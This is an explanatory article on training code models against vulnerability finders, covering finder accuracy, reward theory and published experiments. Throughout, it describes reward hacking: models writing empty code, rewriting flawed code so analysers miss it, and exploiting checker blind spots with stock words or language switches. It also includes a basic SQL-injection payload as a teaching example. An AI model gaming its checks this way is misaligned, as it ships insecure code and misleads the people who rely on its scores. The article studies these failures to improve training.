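# Automated attackers as a training signal for secure code generation

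## Vulnerability finders and how they can train a code model

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner would not allow, such as reveal other people's data. Programmers have long used automated tools to look for such flaws. Language models now write a large share of new code, and researchers have begun to use the same tools to train them. A vulnerability finder, or finder, is any tool or model that examines code for security flaws, either by reading it or by attacking it. A finder can assess any program with almost no human effort, and a training method can use many of these results to update the model. However, the model may learn only to write code in which that particular finder detects no flaws, and such code may still be unsafe.

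SQL injection is a good first example. It is entry 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard numbered list of types of software flaw. Suppose a website looks up a customer by the name that a visitor types into a form. A programmer might write this in Python:

```python
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

The database receives a single string, in which nothing marks off the programmer's words from the visitor's. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the query returns every customer. The safe version is no longer:

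```python
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = %s", (name,))
```

Here the query and the name are sent to the database separately, and the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a name. Programmers call this a parameterised query or a prepared statement. For an honest visitor the two lines do the same thing, so a test that looks up "Smith" passes either way. The request to the model usually doesn't specify which version to write, either. *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, a report by Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, gives this same example of a developer who asks for a database query without specifying how to build it, which leaves the choice to the model.

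### Four kinds of finder

Static analysers, such as CodeQL and Bandit, apply rules to source code without running it. Simple rules match patterns, such as a call to a function known to be risky, and better ones track how data moves through the program. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a data-flow detector that they wrote for training. It marks the places where outside input enters the program (sources) and the operations that raw input must not reach (sinks), then searches for a path from a source to a sink with no cleaning step on the way. In the example, it would report the path from the source, `name`, through the pasted string to the sink, `cur.execute`. Static analysers miss flaws that no rule covers, and they raise false alarms when they fail to recognise a cleaning step. Toolmakers can choose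 which error to reduce at the risk of more of the other. Yao and colleagues designed their detector to miss fewer flaws, whereas they say most other tools favour precision.

A learned detector is a model that judges from source code whether the code is vulnerable. Some teams train one on labelled examples, and others prompt a general language model with a list of security criteria. Its finding is a verdict, sometimes with a reason. Because the code isn't run, the model has to infer from the text what the program would do and whether that would be dangerous, and it can get either wrong. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, add that these verdicts are sensitive to the training data, the prompt and the context.

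A fuzzer runs the program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes. In languages such as C, some flaws corrupt memory without causing a crash, so testers usually build the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program as soon as it touches memory it should not. The fuzzer reports the input that triggered the stop, and false alarms are rare because anyone can replay that input. Fuzzers often miss flaws, though, because they give no information about inputs they never tried. They can also miss flaws that neither crash the program nor trigger the sanitizer. In the database example, the malicious lookup returns too many rows and the program keeps running.

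The newest kind of finder is a language-model agent that writes and runs attacks. It reads the code, thinks up a hostile input and writes a probe, a script that runs the code on that input to see whether something unsafe happens. The finding is the unsafe event itself. Le and colleagues found that a probe can be invalid because it replaces the function it is supposed to attack, or because it carries out the forbidden operation itself and then reports a violation. Their checks rejected 11.39% of the probes in trials on SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 Python tasks set in real software projects. An agent may also get the correct output wrong when it has to state one for its own test. If every attack fails, that shows only that this agent, with this budget, found no way in. Le and colleagues keep a separate verdict, "no evidence", for programs on which no valid probe ran at all.

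A finder's catch rate is the share of flawed programs that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound programs that it flags. Le and colleagues measured both on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 security-critical tasks with its own attack tests. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of "clean" verdicts that would be right if half of all programs were flawed.

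| Finder | What it examines | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Clean verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | source code | 33.58% | 17.95% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | source code | 71.95% | 50.43% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | record of an attack | 99.82% | 23.92% | over 99% |
| Fixed rules | record of an attack | 97.38% | 2.33% | 97% |

On this benchmark, a clean verdict from CodeQL is barely more reliable than a coin toss, yet training would reward clean verdicts. The results in the rows for attack records are far better, but the benchmark supplied those attacks, so the figures measure how well a finder recognises a successful attack and not how well it can devise one.

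Language models have become very good at finding vulnerabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found severe flaws, some of them decades old, in heavily fuzzed projects (quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting*, 2026). Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began testing. AISI rated GPT-5.5 as comparable to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, and Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 is generally available. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind. One of them, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, performs about as well on AISI's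 narrow cyber tasks as Opus 4.6 did in February.

The finder's price also matters, because reinforcement learning may call it on every answer the model writes. Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026) tests how well models find and patch security bugs. The top score on November 5, 2026 was 80.36%, at $3.66 a test. MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.36% at five cents a test, but it took 28 minutes per test, which is slow for a training signal.

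### Filter, reward and repair loop

A finder can filter a model's training data or its outputs. In the first case, a team runs the finder over a collection of code, discards whatever it flags and trains the model on the rest. In the second, the team does no training, but samples several answers to a request and delivers one that the finder did not flag. The finder's score does not update the model directly in either case.

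It does when the finder supplies a reward. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, describe a reward as a mapping from the goals of a task to a signal that training can optimise. In practice it is a number attached to each answer. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, say eight. Each answer $i$ gets a score $r_i$, and the training program compares it with the rest of the group:

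$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The program then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Over thousands of prompts, this changes the kind of code the model tends to write. The score can be very crude. Yao and colleagues, who used an older algorithm related to GRPO, gave an answer 1 for security if their detector found nothing and 0 otherwise.

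If all eight answers get the same score, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A finder that never flags anything is therefore useless as a reward, because it scores every answer the same. This happened in the pilot evaluation in *SecureCodeRL* (2026), which combined unit tests with Bandit's findings. Bandit flagged none of the generated programs, so the security part of the score was at its maximum for every model. Masud and colleagues observe that vulnerability detection and repair often lack a reliable check by execution, whereas unit tests can easily show whether ordinary code works.

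In a repair loop, the model writes a program, the finder reports what it found, the report is added to the prompt, and the model revises the program. Le and colleagues allow up to five rounds. This isn't training, because the weights don't change and the model starts the next task with the same tendencies. But the loop puts similar pressure on the code, since the model keeps revising until the finder has nothing left to report.

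A finder that suits one of these uses may not suit another. A false alarm in a repair loop causes an unnecessary revision, but in reinforcement learning it repeatedly penalises correct code. Le and colleagues worried that this would push the model towards over-defensive programs that work less well, so they let a language model judge unclear cases in the repair loop but based the reward on fixed rules alone. The drawback is that their reward treats every program as safe unless a rule flags it, so a program on which no valid attack ran gets the full security reward.

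### Passing the finder and being safe

Let $v$ be the share of a model's programs that contain a real flaw, $c$ the finder's catch rate and $f$ its false alarm rate. Then the share of programs that pass the finder is

$$\text{pass rate} = (1 - v)(1 - f) + v(1 - c).$$

Training against a finder raises this number, ideally because $v$ falls, which means the code is safer. But the number also rises if $c$ falls. A tool's catch rate can change during training because it depends on the programs the tool examines, and training changes those programs.

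CodeQL's figures from the table show that a higher pass rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer flaws. If half the programs are flawed, about 74% pass. If training removed every flaw, 82% would pass. But 82% would also pass if training removed no flaws and only altered the flawed programs so that CodeQL caught 18% of them instead of 34%.

Researchers need to measure whether $v$ falls as the pass rate rises, and by how much. This requires a held-out evaluation, with tests or finders that were not used in training. Researchers can measure evasion as a rise in the pass rate without a matching fall in real flaws. The term does not imply intent, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely whatever the reason for the high score.

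The simplest way for a model to evade a vulnerability finder is to produce useless output, since an empty file has no vulnerabilities. In early runs by Yao and colleagues, the model learned to write empty code and comments, which unit tests catch immediately.

Superficial rewriting is much harder to spot. The program still works and still has the flaw, but its text no longer matches the analyser's rule or triggers the learned detector. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code and found that optimising a single automated signal invites gaming, including fixes that pass the analyser but don't satisfy reviewers. Unit tests don't catch this, because the rewritten program does its job. Catching it requires an independent check for the same flaw, preferably one that runs an attack against the program.

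A model can also become safe only against the flaws that the finder looks for. It might learn to write parameterised queries every time, which is a real improvement, and still make every mistake for which the finder has no rule. Yao and colleagues' detector covers 18 CWE types, while the tasks in SusVibes span 77. "Evasion" is perhaps too harsh a word for this, since some real flaws do disappear. The harm comes when somebody takes "no findings" to mean "safe", and only tests for other types of flaw will correct that mistake.

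Function and security also need a joint grade because useless code can still be secure. If 80% of a model's answers work and 60% are secure, the share that are both could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. A better measure is the functional-and-secure rate, the share of outputs that do the task and pass the security tests. Yao and colleagues report a rate of this kind, using their own detector to judge security.

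The training reward is usually looser than that. Yao and colleagues used a weighted sum:

$$r = \alpha \, r_{\text{quality}} + (1 - \alpha) \, r_{\text{function}}$$

where the first term is the detector's verdict and the second is the share of unit tests passed. Code that does not run at all scores −1. With both weights at one half, which is how Le and colleagues set theirs, a clean program that runs but fails every unit test scores 0.5. So does a program that works perfectly and has a hole in it. Partial credit of this kind gives the model something to learn from when full success is rare, but it would be a poor way to grade the finished model. Many studies do not look beyond their own target anyway. Kadam counted 70 of the 628 that measured any quality other than the one they set out to improve. When Kadam re-ran 66 techniques on one model, the security techniques lowered detector hits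 far more often than they raised the functional-and-secure rate.

### How secure AI-written code is in 2026

*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organisation. The security company Checkmarx paid for the study and says that it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions. Kabanov gave four models 200 tasks from SusVibes and CyberSecEval, a benchmark of short pieces of code. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to expose. On its *The Weather Report* page, Checkmarx describes that range as a share of the working code, which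 would put the share of all answers that were both functional and secure somewhere between 20% and 34%.

Models do not seem to write vulnerable code mainly out of ignorance. In several cases that Kabanov audited, the model named the right defence in its planning notes and then wrote the vulnerable version. Telling the models to follow good security practice added 1 to 8 percentage points on the repository tasks. Asking them to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Requiring a threat model (a written list of likely attacks) before the code raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure to 43–49%. A security review afterwards raised it to 47–56% but took four to five times as much computing. If a model knows a defence but does not use it by default, training it to do so is an obvious thing to try.

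In other work on SusVibes, agents also score higher on functionality than on security, though the size of the gap varies with the model and the software around it. Le and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, run through the coding tool OpenCode, scored 93.01% on the functional criterion and 28.49% on the security criterion. Kadam tested current models and found that frontier agents write working but insecure code on about 40% of the tasks.

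Veracode's figures look better, but they come from a different kind of test, in which models complete short functions from prompts that do not mention security. According to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), the benchmark has five tasks for each combination of language and flaw type, and Veracode's own static analyser grades the code. The scores are therefore pass rates under a single finder, reported by a company that sells finders. In October 2026 Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62%, up from 56% in the summer, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol sharing the lead at 73%.

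It is hard to say how much of that is progress. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, notes that the summer round covered 11 models and the autumn round 18, so newer and stronger models may account for part of the rise. The four flaw types in the same results average 50.4%, which Vonk could not reconcile with the headline figure. The record score is also a smaller gain than it appears. Veracode gave the previous high as 68%, but a year earlier Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini on an 80-task benchmark. If the benchmark still has 80 tasks, each is worth 1.25 points, and the best score has risen by less than one task in a year.

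Pass rates also vary widely between types of flaw, which the averages don't show. In the October results, the models passed 87.4% of the tasks on weak cryptography and 83.7% of those on SQL injection. On cross-site scripting, where a web page runs text that an attacker supplied, they passed 18%, up from 15% in the summer. On log injection, where unfiltered input ends up in a program's log file, they passed 12.6%. Vonk explains that models can avoid some flaws by habit more easily than others. A model can learn to use parameterised queries, which are safe, as a matter of habit. Log injection has no equivalent safe call, and avoiding it means following input through several functions, perhaps through a database, to wherever it comes out. The pass rate for log injection has stayed at around 12% in every round since Veracode began in July 2025.

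## What theory predicts when a model is trained against an imperfect finder

The simplest use of a finder is as a filter. With $v$, $c$ and $f$ as before (the share of flawed programs, the catch rate and the false alarm rate), Bayes' rule gives the share of passing programs that are still flawed:

$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{v(1-c)}{v(1-c) + (1-v)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 40% of a model's programs are flawed ($v$ = 40%) and the filter is CodeQL, with the catch rate ($c$ = 33.58%) and false alarm rate ($f$ = 17.95%) that Le and colleagues report on CWEval. Out of 1,000 programs, 400 are flawed, and CodeQL passes 266 of them. It also passes 492 of the 600 sound programs and rejects the other 108. About 35% of the programs that pass are therefore still flawed. A hypothetical finder with a catch rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5% would pass 20 flawed programs and 570 sound ones,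 so only 3.4% of those that pass would be flawed. In practice nobody knows $v$ exactly, and estimating how many bugs remain undiscovered is itself a research problem.

Sampling more answers doesn't solve this problem. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied drawing solutions until one passes the unit tests. Resampling can't lower the probability that a wrong solution passes, so accuracy has a ceiling that more computing can't raise. On two coding benchmarks with limited tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because beyond that the harm from wrong solutions that passed outweighed the benefit of trying again.

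### Best-of-n and the penalised optimum

Best-of-n selection returns the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. With a pass/fail finder, this is the same as filtering the model's outputs, so in the CodeQL example a passing answer is still flawed 35% of the time, however large $n$ is.

Best-of-n can't move far from the original model. It picks one of the model's $n$ attempts, so no answer becomes more than $n$ times as likely as it was. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute it for best-of-n as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.2 for eight answers and only 10 for 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves upper bounds on the same quantity.

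Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the model that the last one produced. Developers can restrain it by subtracting a penalty for leaving the starting model $\pi_0$. Training then maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A short proof in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the best possible model under this objective:

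$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

The formula multiplies the starting probability of each answer $y$ by a factor that grows with its reward $R(y)$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With a pass/fail finder the reward is 1 or 0, so every passing answer gets the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$. Passing answers become more likely relative to failing ones, but the ratio between the probabilities of any two passing answers stays the same. For a given task, the mix of flawed and sound code among the passing answers therefore doesn't change.

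Suppose the CodeQL figures above describe a model's answers to one task. With $\beta = 0.5$, the pass rate at the optimum rises from 76% to 96%, while the share of flawed answers falls from 40% to 36%. Weakening the penalty further would lower that share only to about 35%. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this limit the filtered model, meaning the starting model restricted to answers that pass. In this ideal case, reinforcement learning against a pass/fail finder has exactly the same effect as the filter.

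### Why real training departs from the optimum

One reason is that the penalty is often weak or absent. Without it, as Dymetman points out, a model that writes the same passing answer every time gets as much reward as one that keeps its original variety, even if that answer is a flawed program that the finder misses. A small penalty can also fail, because a real network usually can't reproduce the ideal distribution and training only approximates it. In a toy example with five possible answers, Dymetman compares a model that passes 93% of the time and nearly keeps the original mix with one that passes 98% of the time and gives a single answer in 88% of cases. If the penalty is small enough, the second scores higher on the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure towards a single answer comes from maximising average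 reward. The penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning.

Sampling is another reason, because the formula weighs every possible answer, whereas GRPO samples perhaps eight at a time. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare the result to genetic drift, in which a variant spreads or dies out partly by luck. They also show that when GRPO has no penalty, the correct solution that was most common at the start tends to take over, even with perfect sampling. They derive this for correct answers, but Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts. This process can't amplify an answer that the model never writes, but it would entrench a flaw that the finder misses if the model usually writes queries that way, and would help to remove the flaw if the model's usual way is sound.

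Graded scores don't treat all passing answers equally. If a learned detector gives one program 0.9 and another 0.8, training multiplies the first program's probability relative to the second's by 2.7 when $\beta = 0.1$, and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.01$. If the higher-scoring program is the flawed one, this shifts the model toward flawed code. A similar problem arises when whole approaches differ in average reward. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent a model from concentrating on one strategy once the reward gap between the best two is large enough relative to $\beta$.

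The formula also treats each task separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. Huang and colleagues show that an update that makes one answer likelier also raises the probability of other answers that depend on the weights in a similar way. They derived and tested this within single mathematics problems, where solutions that used the same method reinforced each other much more than those that used different methods. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), models saw each arithmetic problem only once and still learned tricks for passing a faulty checker, so the tricks must have carried over from one problem to the next. A safe coding habit could presumably spread in the same way.

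### Overoptimisation

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in bulk, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised models of the GPT-3 family against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which first rose and then fell as optimisation went on.

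With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $a$ describes the early gains and $b$ the later damage. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting value at $d = a/b$. The team chose this curve after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so they withstood more optimisation. Reinforcement learning had to move much further from the starting model than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and gave no extra gold score at a given distance, though the team warned that this result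 might depend on their settings.

They offered two explanations. They mostly attributed the fall in the gold score to training, which moved the answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. Some of the optimisation would also go into selecting lucky noise in the proxy, but if the proxy were simply the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, the gold score would keep rising. They did not expect to see models actively manipulate the proxy, because they thought those models were too weak to do so. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits later methods that train no separate reward model. The fitted constants are specific to that setting, but the rise and fall also occurs elsewhere. Le and colleagues report a similar pattern when they train a small code model against security proxies.

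### Random errors

Recent work is mostly about verifiers, which are programs that mark an answer right or wrong, and it mostly covers mathematics and ordinary coding. A finder is a verifier for security. The error terms can be confusing. In this literature, a "false positive" is a wrong answer that passes, which for a finder means a missed flaw, and a "false negative" is a false alarm.

Rad and colleagues worked out what happens when a verifier errs at random, with a fresh draw for every answer. The outcome depends on a quantity $J$, which in the terms used here is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, $J = c - f$. In the simplest version of their model, the share of bad answers changes at the rate

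$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,v^2(1-v)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the spread of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, $v$ falls towards zero, and a noisier verifier only makes this slower. If $J$ is zero, nothing systematic happens, and if it is negative, the bad answers take over.

To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python tasks and flipped unit test verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation tasks on the first attempt.

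| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Tasks solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change is as predicted, but the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up. At the same $J$, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which one model still learned well with the rewards of 40% of questions flipped, while another collapsed at 30%.

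On CWEval, CodeQL has a $J$ of 0.16, so under the random-error theory, training would slowly eliminate flaws. The filter calculation, with the same error rates, left 35% of the passing code flawed. The results differ because the theory assumes that errors are random. If they were, any flawed program would pass 66% of the time and any sound one 82% of the time, so flawed programs would receive less reward on average and training would gradually suppress them. But CodeQL applies fixed rules and gives the same program the same verdict every time. A flawed program that the rules don't cover receives the full reward on every attempt, just as a sound one does, and taking more samples doesn't correct this error.

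### Systematic blind spots

Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an otherwise perfect checker to which they had added known errors. Random errors delayed learning. Systematic rejections of right answers also delayed it, because the models learned to avoid whatever the checker rejected. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese, and another padded its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language-detection software to misclassify them.

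Checkers that systematically accepted wrong answers did more damage. In one experiment the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and in another any answer that contained "python". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6% respectively, compared with 85.6% for an error-free checker. In the "Certainly" runs the model mostly opened with the word and then solved the problem properly. In the "python" runs it wrote a program it could not run and made up the result. The damage depended on how common the rewarded habit was at the start and whether it accompanied good or bad answers. Rare habits that accompanied bad answers tended to die out. Using the error-free checker at every tenth step was enough to rescue the runs that had levelled off, but the collapsing runs needed it at every second step. Even then, in most cases the models kept the trick and combined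 it with correct reasoning.

The researchers planted those errors, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in a widely used set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. One group of runs earned rewards for passing those tests, and an otherwise identical group earned them for passing about a hundred extra tests per task. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, and almost half of the wrongly accepted programs contained real bugs. But on held-out tasks, the two groups ended only 0.20 points apart. Wrongly accepted programs made up about the same share of answers throughout training, and the untrained model was already writing the same wrong programs.

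Training raised the pass rate and left the existing errors in place, which is close to what the formula for pass/fail rewards predicts, even though Zhang used no KL penalty. Because the errors were already present, a check before training can locate the problem. When Zhang sampled 16 answers per task from the untrained model, the tasks where the weak tests accepted wrong answers were largely the ones that leaked reward later (a rank correlation of 0.80). The main experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps, and its bugs were functional ones. A stronger model that trains for longer may find errors that it rarely made before training.

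Models do find such errors in some verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe a run against a language-model judge that tended to reward stock openings, in which 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. The survey concludes that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the errors. Applying this conclusion to code security is an extrapolation, since most of the surveyed experiments used mathematics.

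### Whether a more accurate finder is harder to exploit

A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers offers some protection, but it is an unreliable guide to how training will go. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a small verifier, fine-tuned to judge mathematics answers, that did well on fixed data. During reinforcement learning, its rewards drifted away from the reference verdicts from GPT-4o, and training eventually collapsed. Neither a rule-based verifier nor the same small model before fine-tuning showed this instability. Egashira and colleagues saw something similar with a checker that accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one. Accepting near misses only above or only below the right answer produced fewer errors at the start than accepting them on both sides, but training went worse, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate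 or underestimate.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model is not necessarily a better teacher. If it gives nearly the same score to everything the current model writes, the model has little to learn from, as with the Bandit reward in *SecureCodeRL*. The best reward model also depends on which model is being trained, because the same reward model can separate one model's answers well and another's hardly at all.

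Large differences in a judge's accuracy seem to matter. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak judge, which agreed with a panel of stronger models 76–82% of the time, with one that agreed 92% of the time. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the share of newly credited points that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training under the weak judge on medical questions, with no such trend under the strong judge. In another study they cite, training with judges that were 81% accurate or less left the model worse than it started, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

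Even a good accuracy figure for a verifier can go out of date as the model changes. One verifier in the survey caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also finds that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, and that adding judges can make results worse if the judges miss the same errors. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

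## Experiments that reward a model for passing a static analyser or learned detector

Many projects reward a code model for passing unit tests, but *From Evaluation to Optimisation* (2026), a paper on predicting types of flaw, describes reward-driven training aimed at security as still scarce. The published experiments differ in which analyser or detector they use, how they guard against useless code, and how they grade the trained model. The grading method largely determines how much a good result shows. If an experiment uses the same tool for training and grading, a higher score shows only that the model has learned to pass that tool on new tasks.

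### A data-flow analyser and unit tests

Yao and colleagues, who called their method REAL, found CodeQL unexpectedly ineffective on one of their task sets and wrote the data-flow detector described earlier. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight code model, at 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of coding tasks. SecCodePLT+ has 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks and covers 17 types of flaw. SafeSQL has 339 training tasks and 85 test tasks, all about SQL injection. The reward was a weighted sum of the detector's verdict and the share of unit tests passed.

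The reward includes unit tests because the early runs, which rewarded security alone, ended in empty code and comments. Yao and colleagues later trained the same models on each half of the reward separately. In the table, "clean" means the detector found nothing, and the figures are percentages of the test tasks.

| Tasks and model | Reward | Works | Clean | Works and clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
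| SecCodePLT+, 0.5B | before training | 12.8 | 36.0 | 3.7 |
| | function only | 73.2 | 14.0 | 8.5 |
| | security only | 7.3 | 92.7 | 7.3 |
| | both | 58.5 | 79.9 | 39.6 |
| SafeSQL, 7B | before training | 64.7 | 88.2 | 58.8 |
| | function only | 87.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| | security only | 63.5 | 100 | 63.5 |
| | both | 85.9 | 100 | 85.9 |

After training with the security reward alone, 93% of the smallest model's programs were clean, but only 7% worked. On the same tasks, 34% of the largest (7B) model's programs worked after this training, slightly more than the 30% before it.

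The function-only runs are more worrying because training on unit tests alone is common. On SafeSQL, 75 of the 7B model's 85 test programs were clean before training and only 5 afterwards. The two smaller models ended up about as low. A query built by joining strings passes the unit tests as easily as a parameterised one, so the reward did not favour parameterised queries, and the model apparently learned to build them from strings instead. The effect depends heavily on the tasks, though. On SecCodePLT+, the same reward lowered the 7B model's clean rate only from 39% to 35%.

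With both halves of the reward, the 7B model's clean rate on SecCodePLT+ rose from 39% to 83%, and the share of programs that were both clean and working rose from 11% to 62%. But the detector that supplied the reward also judged which programs were clean. If it never raised a false alarm, the clean rate would be $1 - vc$, where $v$ is the share of programs with flaws and $c$ is the share of those that the detector catches. The clean rate therefore gives only the product $vc$, which fell from 0.61 to 0.17. The fall could mean that the share of flawed programs dropped from 76% to 21% while the catch rate stayed at 80%, or that 76% of programs stayed flawed while the catch rate dropped from 80% to 22%.

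Some of the improvement is almost certainly real. Yao and colleagues show the 0.5B model's answers to one SafeSQL task at three stages of training. The first answer pastes the user's input into the query and uses AND where the task required OR. The second parameterises the query but still uses AND. The third corrects the logic and also converts the input to a number before using it. For SQL injection, the easiest way to pass the detector is probably to fix the flaw properly. The improvement on other types of flaw is less certain, because the detector relies on heuristics to recognise code that sanitises input.

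As a comparison, the team also fine-tuned models directly on the safe reference solutions, but the results are hard to interpret. At 3B, 89% of the resulting programs worked, but the detector passed only 51% of them. Perhaps the models learned to solve the tasks without learning the security habits in the examples. Or the detector may flag a good deal of sound code, in which case part of REAL's lead comes only from learning what this detector accepts. Running the detector on the reference solutions would help decide between these explanations.

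The same problem affects the team's comparison of two security rewards. Both task sets come with safety unit tests, which run the program and check that it behaves safely. At 7B on SecCodePLT+, the models trained on those tests scored 47% for clean code, against 83% for the models trained on the detector. But the detector also produced these scores, which favours the models trained on it. A fair comparison would score both groups with the safety tests as well. The detector-trained models also wrote more working code (76% against 63%), and the scoring problem doesn't affect that result, because the functional tests treat both groups alike.

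The models trained on the safety tests lost this comparison, but the evidence for them is better because their training did not use the detector that graded them. On SafeSQL, the detector passed 46% of the 3B model's programs before that training and 88% after it. The gains on SecCodePLT+ were much smaller, and the 0.5B model did not improve there. Le and colleagues have since retrained models on REAL's reward and graded them with tests that no reward had used. At 3B, the score on those tests eventually fell while the training reward was still rising.

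### Broken code that looks clean

A static analyser may also find nothing in a program only because the program is broken. *SecureCodeRL* compared three open models on competitive programming tasks before any training. DeepSeek-6.7B wrote valid Python 83.4% of the time and StarCoder2-7B only 20.2% of the time. The security check, mainly Bandit, passed 96.3% of DeepSeek's programs and 99.7% of StarCoder2's, so StarCoder2 looked like the safest of the three even though most of its programs were broken.

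They then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the reward

$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{func}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{sec}}$$

where the second term comes from Bandit. The first gives partial credit in steps: 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing anything at all, and the rest for passing tests. The evaluation used 20 prompts per model. The best version wrote valid code for 12 of them and passed at least one test on a single prompt. As noted earlier, Bandit flagged nothing, even in a version whose code was valid only 15% of the time. The average total score was 0.40 or 0.41, barely above the 0.4 that every program got for security. The run suggests that partial credit helps a weak model to get started, but it can't show anything about security.

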